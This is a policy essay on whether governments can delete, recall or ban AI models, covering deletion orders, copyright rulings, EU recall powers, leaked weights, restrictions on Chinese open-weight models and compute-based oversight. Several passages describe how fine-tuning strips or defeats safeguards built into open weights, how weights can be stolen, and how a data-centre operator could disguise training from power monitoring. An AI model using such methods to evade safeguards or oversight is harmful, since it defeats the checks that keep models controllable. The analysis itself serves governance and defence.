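Deletion orders are harder to apply to derived models. The orders cover models developed "in whole or in part" with the forbidden data, which would usually include a later version that started from the same weights. It is less clear whether they cover a new model trained only on the old model's outputs, since its developers never used the original data. Everalbum, by then a face recognition business called Paravision, said its latest model used no data from the photo app. A company that has time to train a replacement can obey a deletion order and lose very little.

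### When deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a developer must destroy the whole model if any of the training data is unlawful. Suppose a developer trains a model on a billion photos, 1,000 of which it obtained unlawfully. Those photos are one-millionth of the data, and the model would almost certainly work just as well without them. Under the usual wording of the FTC's orders, the developer would still have to destroy the model.

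FTC officials have defended model deletion as a form of disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up the gains from the wrong. Wilf-Townsend objects that disgorgement requires a causal link between the wrong and the gains, and must be proportionate to them. He would have courts apply the traditional principles of equity, the branch of law from which such orders come. A judge would consider:

- how culpable the defendant was, including whether it knew that the data was unlawful;
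- how the harm from keeping the model compares with the harm from destroying it, for the plaintiff, the defendant and third parties;
- whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

On this test, Everalbum's models were a reasonable target, because the FTC alleged that the company had misled the people whose faces it used. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's cases so far were plausibly proportionate. He is more worried about private lawsuits over very large models, in which a plaintiff with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and win a settlement far larger than the harm.

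If the test makes unlawful data safer to use when a company mixes it into a much larger collection, the biggest developers have the least to fear. Judges could limit this problem by weighing culpability heavily, so that a developer who knowingly took the data couldn't escape by pointing to how much other data it had.

### Whether weights are a copy

Copyright law is another possible basis for ordering a model's deletion. Courts in many countries can order the destruction of infringing copies, so it matters whether a model's weights count as a copy of the works it was trained on. If they don't, a copyright owner may still sue over the copying during training, or over particular outputs, but will find it harder to get the model itself deleted.

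In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* on the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had brought the case. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, even though nobody could point to the numbers that stored them, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. GEMA won an injunction and a right to damages, but not an order to destroy the models. OpenAI could comply by preventing the models from containing and producing the lyrics.

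A week earlier, the High Court in London reached a different result about Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty, a photo agency, argued that the model was an infringing copy imported into Britain by Stability. The judge agreed that an "article" under the statute could be intangible, but held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photos. Getty had dropped its main claim, which concerned training, because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain.

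The judgments conflict less than they appear to, because the courts had different evidence and applied different statutes. The Munich court had evidence that the models could output particular lyrics almost word for word, while the evidence in London was that the model contained no photos. A model can memorise a few famous songs and keep only general patterns from most of its training data. OpenAI could appeal in Germany, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

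American courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models when it sued in 2023. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 required it to destroy pirated book files but not the models. Most copyright owners may be satisfied with money and the removal of source files, since they generally want payment more than the destruction of a model.

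Even if Getty had won, the effect would have been limited. A court could have stopped Stability from supplying Stable Diffusion in Britain, but the public had been downloading the weights since 2022.

### Recall under European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to providing a general power to withdraw models. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

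The Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems, which are finished products, but not for the models inside them. Recalling a system means trying to disable it, take it out of service or get it back from the businesses that use it. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply. For a closed model, a provider can do both by cutting off European customers.

The provider of an open-weight model can still withdraw it by taking down its own download page and asking hosting sites to remove their copies. Recall is much more doubtful. The provider could warn users and stop offering updates, but it can't disable a file on someone else's computer, and a permissive licence may leave it no legal right to demand the file back. The provider may not face an impossible duty, though, because the definition of recall covers measures "aiming to achieve" a return or shutdown and doesn't require success.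 National authorities can also act against businesses that have built the model into a product. These businesses are much easier to find than private users.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have required developers, before training one of the largest models, to be able to promptly stop the training, the model and any derivatives. Lawmakers had limited this duty to copies under the developer's control after open-weight developers objected. The bill therefore would not have covered downloaded copies, and it would have guaranteed a power that commercial developers mostly already have, as Anthropic later showed by shutting down Fable 5.

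### Stolen weights

All these orders work only if nobody besides the known holders has a copy of the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta sent takedown notices but did not regain control of them. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. In both cases the developer had chosen the recipients and lost control of the model through just one of them.

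Outsiders can also steal a model's weights. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, listed 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. They judged that protection against the most capable governments would take years to build. A developer that merely keeps its weights private may stop ordinary criminals but still lose the weights to a foreign intelligence agency, which is unlikely to announce the theft.

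Because model files are large, limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights can give security staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 39 hours to copy out a 140-gigabyte model and about 23 days to copy out a two-terabyte one. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive. It also wouldn't stop distillation, which requires only the answers that customers normally receive.

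If a model has been stolen, its developer can still obey a withdrawal order by switching off its own service, which has filters and monitoring, but the thief's copy will keep running without them.

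## Restricting open-weight models after release

The American government could switch off Fable 5 because it knew who held the weights. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it almost immediately loses track of who has them.

### How published weights spread

Developers usually post the files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and Chinese developers often use Alibaba's ModelScope as well. People download the files to company servers, university clusters and home computers, and many then publish their own versions. Some compress the model by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to 35 gigabytes, usually with a modest loss of quality. Others fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, or merge it with another model by combining the two sets of weights. A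 fine-tuner may publish only the changes, in an adapter file that can be less than 1% of the size of the original model and works only with that model.

Each of these changes alters the file's fingerprint, so a list of banned fingerprints would let Hugging Face catch only exact copies. The site shows which models were built from which, but it relies mostly on uploaders to name the model they started with, and anyone evading a ban could leave that out.

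Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads. The number of people and organizations holding copies is certainly much smaller, but nobody knows by how much. A server that downloads the files whenever it restarts can add to the count each time, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to 500 machines adds only one.

Usage figures are also incomplete. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites data from OpenRouter, an American service that routes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. People who sign up for such a service probably shop around for cheap models, so the share in the wider economy may be lower. On the other hand, OpenRouter's data exclude anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

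Some Americans use Chinese models without knowing it. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated such uses together with the House committee on China, warns that a company can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees compare this with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove and replace. That programme was slow and expensive, even though physical equipment is easier for inspectors to find than a renamed model inside another product.

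### LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

The leaked LLaMA weights spread from early March 2023 through a BitTorrent link on the forum 4chan, so Meta had no host to notify. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran a compressed version of the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. On 13 March Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version they had spent less than $600 fine-tuning to follow instructions.

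Meta's takedown notices had some effect. GitHub removed a popular script for downloading the weights, and the script's author said that people who had posted derived models on Hugging Face were making them private. The team behind Vicuna, a model derived from LLaMA, published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to obtain the original weights themselves. Meta's licence allowed only research, which gave businesses a reason to avoid the model, and several groups set out to train similar models that companies could lawfully use. But anyone could still download LLaMA through BitTorrent. In July Meta released Llama 2 on terms that allowed commercial use, and most people lost interest in the original, so the long-term effect of the takedowns was never tested.

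The American company Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion in October 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links behind the model's training data, linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The Observatory recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 without added safeguards, where feasible. At the end of August 2024 Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face without giving a public reason.

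Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working. Another account on Hugging Face soon posted a mirror, and users only had to change the download address. The licence let anyone redistribute the model, so the account didn't need Runway's permission.

This was a much weaker measure than a ban. A government could have ordered Hugging Face to delete the mirror and refuse new ones, which would have disrupted access for longer. But by then people had been downloading the model for almost two years.

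### What the developer gives up

When Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5, every user got it at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it. The developer also can't see what people ask the model, close an abuser's account, limit the number of requests or switch the model off in one country. The developer still controls its own download page and the next model, and keeps whatever rights the licence gives it.

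Outsiders can also remove the safeguards that a developer trained into the weights. The Financial Times and the safety group Alice confirmed this in tests reported in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The maker of one removal tool told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He had an interest in making his tool sound popular, and downloads are again a poor guide to the number of holders. Still, an official who wanted to recall one of the original models would also have to find its altered versions.

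Supporters and critics of open weights agree that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that more than 200 companies and organisations signed in July 2026, opposes a ban but accepts that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. In a statement the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers cannot withdraw weights after releasing them.

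### Building restrictions into the weights

Researchers have tried to make dangerous uses difficult even for someone who has the files and can change them. One method is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates attacks before release. Tamirisa and colleagues described a version in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their procedure repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, checks how much harmful ability the copy has gained, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will gain less. In simplified form, it searches for the weights θ that minimise

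λ · E[H(attack(θ))] + U(θ)

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, H measures its harmful ability and U measures how badly the original model does at ordinary tasks. E is the average over many kinds of attack, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance.

The researchers reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. About four months later, Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that modest changes to the fine-tuning settings could defeat this method and an earlier one. The defender has to anticipate attacks before release, because nobody can recall a released copy and an attacker can try any number of attacks on it.

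Another method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing subject with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (short chunks of text) about it. The models still performed poorly on the subject, and they resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. The filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities.

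This is a much better result, but the attack still took little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the attack needed about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. A single data-centre chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in under nine hours. A well-funded attacker could train for far longer if they could find enough suitable text and knew how to use it. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, so a search tool might restore some of what the developer had removed.

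Filtering training data is best suited to knowledge that ordinary users rarely need. It would be much less useful against hacking, because a model learns to find software flaws from much the same material it needs to learn to program well.

### Licences that a developer can revoke

A developer can write a right of withdrawal into the licence. Meta may end a user's Llama licence if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the files. The licence for Stable Diffusion went further, reserving a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and asking users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the files contained no mechanism for remote restriction, so the developer would have had to find the user and go to court. It might lose, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, and a contract generally binds only the people who accept it.

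In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta's terms forbade this and the company called it unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop the researchers.

Many Chinese developers haven't kept even a legal right to withdraw their models. DeepSeek and Z.ai have released leading models under the MIT licence, which has no termination clause, and Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which makes the copyright licence irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms. But some newer licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Developers can probably enforce such terms against a well-known company, because it has money and a reputation to lose.

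None of this limits a government. Congress could forbid Americans to use a model whose developer had promised never to revoke the licence.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. The model came close to the best American models in several rankings. Officials in Washington were already discussing how to discourage companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, lists procurement limits, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure among the options.

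A few days before the planned release, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". At the time, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some designations seemed certain.

The Entity List would have been an odd way to stop Americans from using a model. Companies need a licence to supply listed organisations with American goods and technology, so listing a Chinese developer mainly restricts what it can receive. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, was already on the list, and its weights were still public. In July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work. Running the model on its own hardware also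 kept its sensitive data in-house.

Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with a developer at all. But a company that already has the weights can use them without dealing with the developer again. The *Van Loon* judges' doubts about sanctioning software that nobody controls might also apply to freely licensed weights.

### What a ban could reach

A law written for the purpose could do more than either of these.

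| Target | What the government could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Order American sites to remove the files and reject new uploads | Foreign sites, BitTorrent, altered copies under new names |
| Cloud companies | Forbid them to offer the model | Foreign clouds, and customers who rent machines and load the weights themselves |
| Business users | Fine companies that run the model | Undisclosed use, including inside products from other companies |
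| Government suppliers | Refuse to buy products that contain it | Purely private sales |
| Private holders | Make possession an offence | Copies on devices that police have no reason to search |
| Foreign hosts and users | Ask other governments to act | Everyone in countries that decline |

In a 1998 article on internet privacy law, the American law professor Peter Swire used two terms that are useful for the people in this table, elephants and mice. An elephant is a large organisation with offices and assets in the country. It may fight a rule in court or lobby against it, but it can't hide. Mice are small and mobile, and new ones appear faster than anyone can catch them. Hugging Face, Amazon and Airbnb are elephants. A hobbyist with a drive full of models is a mouse, and so is a criminal who rents servers under a false name.

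The law mostly reaches large companies, so the effect of a ban on small, hard-to-catch users depends on how much they need those companies' help. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks they need it a lot. He opposes banning open-weight models as a category, but he wants a ban on any model, open or closed, that fails a mandatory safety review. He argues that people who wanted to use a banned model would have to find the weights on a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are covered by American law. He compares the claim that only bad actors would keep a banned model to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and argues that governments have restricted guns anyway and saved lives.

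The evidence on blocking pirate sites gives MacCarthy some support, at least where courts blocked many sites at once. Most people would not look for a forbidden model if the familiar sites had removed it and no reputable company would run it. But people could still get the weights from ModelScope or through BitTorrent, and anyone with suitable hardware could run the model without a cloud company.

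The comparison with guns works for limiting the availability of models, but not for removing them. When an owner hands in a gun, there is one fewer in circulation, but someone who deletes a model may have kept copies. MacCarthy also mentions child abuse images, which are a closer match because they are files. Police have never eliminated them, yet hardly anyone concludes that the law against them is pointless.

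MacCarthy accepts that hosts and users abroad are the main gap, and he proposes cooperating with China to address it. He would give the United States more leverage by making access to the American market conditional on passing the review. A developer that gives its weights away has less to lose from exclusion than a carmaker, although Chinese developers also sell hosted services and licences to American customers.

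The intermediaries would be reluctant to cooperate. Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed the July letter against prohibition. They would presumably obey a clear order, as GitHub did when the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, but they would probably lobby against it and interpret it narrowly.

### Whether a ban would stop the right people

Amodei objects that banning American businesses from using Chinese weights would do nothing to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would probably help his company, Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones. He favours other measures that would also help Anthropic, including tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

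Amodei's objection and MacCarthy's argument are compatible because they concern different bans. Amodei is discussing a ban on use by companies, which affects only companies. MacCarthy would also stop websites and cloud services from supplying the model, which would inconvenience some attackers and probably stop the careless ones, who might otherwise use whatever was on the first site they tried.

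Amodei would instead require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Testers can measure what an attacker could do with an open-weight model by attacking its safeguards themselves first. This addresses the common objection that such tests are pointless because an attacker will strip out the safeguards that helped the model pass. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

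Tests would have to come before publication, though, and American law can't easily force a Chinese developer to wait. The House Homeland Security Committee relays an unnamed American developer's claim that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If the claim is right, a test in September could have shown that Zhipu's model was dangerous, but it could not have got the weights back. Amodei acknowledges that testing would need China's participation.

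The July letter's signatories make a different case, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is an example. Amodei doubts that broad access always favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccination campaign would take years. Whether broad access favours defenders may well depend on the field. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, although many owners may not install the fix, as happened with Conficker.

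JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, argues that governments should regulate "conduct, not code". He asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat an American company that runs one on its own servers, a model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. He would rather have prosecutors pursue fraud and trade-secret theft. He suggests that the government could also restrict certain organisations' access to advanced chips, and decline to buy Chinese models without forbidding private companies to run them. He is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but anyone drafting a ban would still need to answer his questions.

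Just Security adds the practical objection that export controls on open models would end open access by requiring developers to check who their customers were, yet would do little about misuse inside the United States.

The weakness of punishing conduct is that it comes after the harm and requires the police to catch somebody. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Hacking a bank was already a crime, but the law evidently didn't deter this attacker, and an American rule against business use wouldn't have either. Society can tolerate such failures for ordinary fraud, but the case for controlling the model itself is much stronger when an attack might kill a great many people.

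### What Washington has enacted

The United States appears not to have banned private use of Chinese open-weight models by early December 2026. Reuters reported in November that officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, The Straits Times). They were considering a rule that would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, to disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. Such a rule would affect only large, visible companies, and would deter them only if their customers cared about their use of Chinese AI.

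Restrictions on the government's own use have gone further. A Department of Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. On 20 November the chairmen of the two House committees recommended extending such restrictions to other Chinese models and to federal contract work. They also wanted operators of critical infrastructure to remove the models from sensitive functions, but they did not recommend a ban for everyone.

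*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that were before Congress in mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten named Chinese companies, or derivatives of those models.

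The defence bill defines derivatives broadly, as models that owe their weights, parameters or training outputs substantially to a restricted model, through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. This covers modified models that a list of file fingerprints would miss, but it is hard to apply. An expert could compare a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's, since the two sets are close. But a distilled model learned only from the original's answers and may share no weights with it, so a buyer would have to rely mostly on the supplier's disclosures. The bill also leaves officials to decide what counts as "substantial".

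Procurement rules can still influence private companies. A software firm that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers may drop a Chinese model entirely rather than maintain two versions of its product. Zhou expects some companies to do this. Companies that never sell to the government don't have this reason to drop the model.

BIS's November rule on remote access to chips, the main restriction that took effect in the autumn, does not apply to published weights. The analysts quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* expect it to affect future models. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

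### Britain's offence for one kind of model

Britain has gone further than the United States by making it an offence to possess an AI model made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies to any such "CSA image-generator", which can be a program, a file or an online service. Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers one could face up to five years in prison.

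Parliament defined these models by their purpose, so changing the file or its name does not take a model outside the definition. The definition also excludes ordinary image generators. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the offence is aimed at people who optimise existing models to produce abuse images, and that it will not criminalise AI developers. An offender's adapter file would be illegal, while the general model it works with would remain lawful. The rule is practical because nobody has to recall a model with millions of legitimate users, but offenders can still get that model.

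The Act treats hosting companies and private holders differently. A hosting company commits no offence if it didn't know that a user had uploaded such a model and removes it promptly after finding out. A private holder has a defence if they received the model without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Security testers will need permission to hold these models, and another part of the Act lets ministers grant it.

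Police will rarely find such a model by looking for it. The Act lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse material, but their scan detects only files already in a national database of such material, so it would miss a newly altered model. More often, police will probably come across the model on a computer they have seized for another reason. The offence then lets prosecutors charge the owner even if they can't prove that the owner made any images.

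The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence was not in force at first. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, and the official text still marked section 72 as prospective in late August. In October, The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) described the ban as if it already applied, but a news summary is weak evidence that ministers had since set a start date.

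The problem was growing as Parliament acted. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and helps remove it, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with a little over 4,500 in the whole of 2025. These figures are too early to show whether the new offence works. They also count images, and one person with one model can make thousands, so a fall in the number of websites offering the models would be better evidence of suppression.

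## How rules based on computing power work

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, so a government can act before there are any weights to copy. The European Union and California therefore place extra legal duties on developers based on how much computing power they use for training, and the United States restricts who may buy the most advanced chips. Some researchers also want inspectors to check what the chips have been used for.

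### Four properties of large-scale compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models because officials can detect it, suppliers can deny people access to it, it can be measured, and only a few companies can produce the chips.

Large clusters are easy to detect because of their size. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip behind many of the leading models of 2024, draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. There are more now, but the newest are also larger and harder to hide. In 2025 an environmental group photographed xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis from the air with an infrared camera and counted 33 gas turbines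 giving off heat, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. However, an official who finds a data centre still doesn't know what its chips are computing, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

Users can be excluded from computing power because a chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect them. But the holder has to know whom to exclude. Customers abroad can also rent chips over a network without importing any, which is the reason for BIS's November rule on remote access.

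Computing power is simple to measure in principle, because officials can count chips and manufacturers publish how many operations a second each can perform. The totals are approximate, since chips rarely run at full speed and work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 chip, for example, peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips still depends on a few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Google and Amazon now design chips for their own data centres, but they also rely on TSMC. The main exception is China, where SMIC has made advanced chips for Huawei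 since 2023 using older ASML machines, at a higher cost. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML has told investors China will provide about 20% of its revenue this year. The United States and its allies therefore have a great deal of influence over the best chips, but less over good chips below that level.

### Counting the compute in a training run

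The estimate of six operations per weight for each token gives the usual formula for training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

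Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but well below California's 10^26.

Many newer models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so N is much smaller than the total parameter count. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total, although Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters. Under a threshold based on parameters, like the one in China's draft, Kimi K2 would rank above Llama.

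To convert FLOP into chips, suppose that an H100 averages 40% of its peak during training. Then a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 100 days with roughly 29,000 H100s, which would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. At that price the run would cost about $126 million. Nvidia's next generation of chips is more than twice as fast, so a developer with those would need fewer. Even so, this is far beyond a hobbyist or a typical university, though several companies own many times as many chips.

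### Duties above a threshold and limits on chips

Developers can still train models that exceed the European and Californian thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

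These duties usually don't apply to businesses that adapt someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that, under the Commission's rule of thumb, they become responsible if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

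California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 FLOP to train, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

Both thresholds will apply to more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 would exceed 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, recommends letting officials change the threshold or replace compute with another measure.

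Limits on chips apply to the buyer, whatever the buyer plans to compute. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, a bill with two thresholds for a chip's power. Exporters would need a licence to sell chips above the lower threshold and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. According to Eastland, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach this bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed the package.

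| Rule | What officials count | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute, 10^25 FLOP | Developer must notify, test and report |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, 10^26 FLOP | Developer must publish and report |
| President Biden's 2023 order on AI (revoked in 2025) | A cluster's peak speed, 10^20 operations a second | Owner had to tell the government |
| AI Overwatch Act (pending) | Power of a single chip | Exporter needs a licence or may not sell |
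| Aguirre's proposed cap | All compute behind a model's output, from 10^27 FLOP | Nobody may exceed it |

A badly placed threshold does more damage in the last two rows than in the first three. If the EU's threshold covers a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests. If a rule wrongly stops a laboratory from buying chips, it may not be able to do its research at all.

### From declarations to power meters

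The easiest way for a regulator to find out how much compute a developer used is to ask. Developers in the EU may estimate it from their chips' running time or from the model's design, as long as the figure is accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. That is precise enough to tell which side of the threshold Llama 3.1 405B falls on, but a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP might be over the threshold. A developer could also lie and report a lower number.

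Cloud companies could catch some false reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they already record which chips a customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected, so they would notice a customer who rented 29,000 chips for 100 days. But they might not know who that customer really was. SB 1047 would have made data centres check the identity of anyone who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in 2024, according to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Google, Meta and xAI, however, train models in their own data centres, so a company under investigation would be keeping its own records.

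Inspectors could visit such data centres and compare the chips with the company's declarations. They could also trace spending. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million under the restrictions of one proposed treaty. A project that expensive usually involves purchase records, building work and employees who know about it. According to the paper, none of these methods would be enough on its own to stop a determined government.

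Power use is harder to falsify. During training, thousands of chips compute in step, exchange results and start again, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test an algorithm that tracks this rhythm. With two power readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of declared inference as training.

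An operator could hide the rhythm by making the amount of work vary greatly from one step to the next. At its strongest, this disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the algorithm still detected at least 87% of training runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

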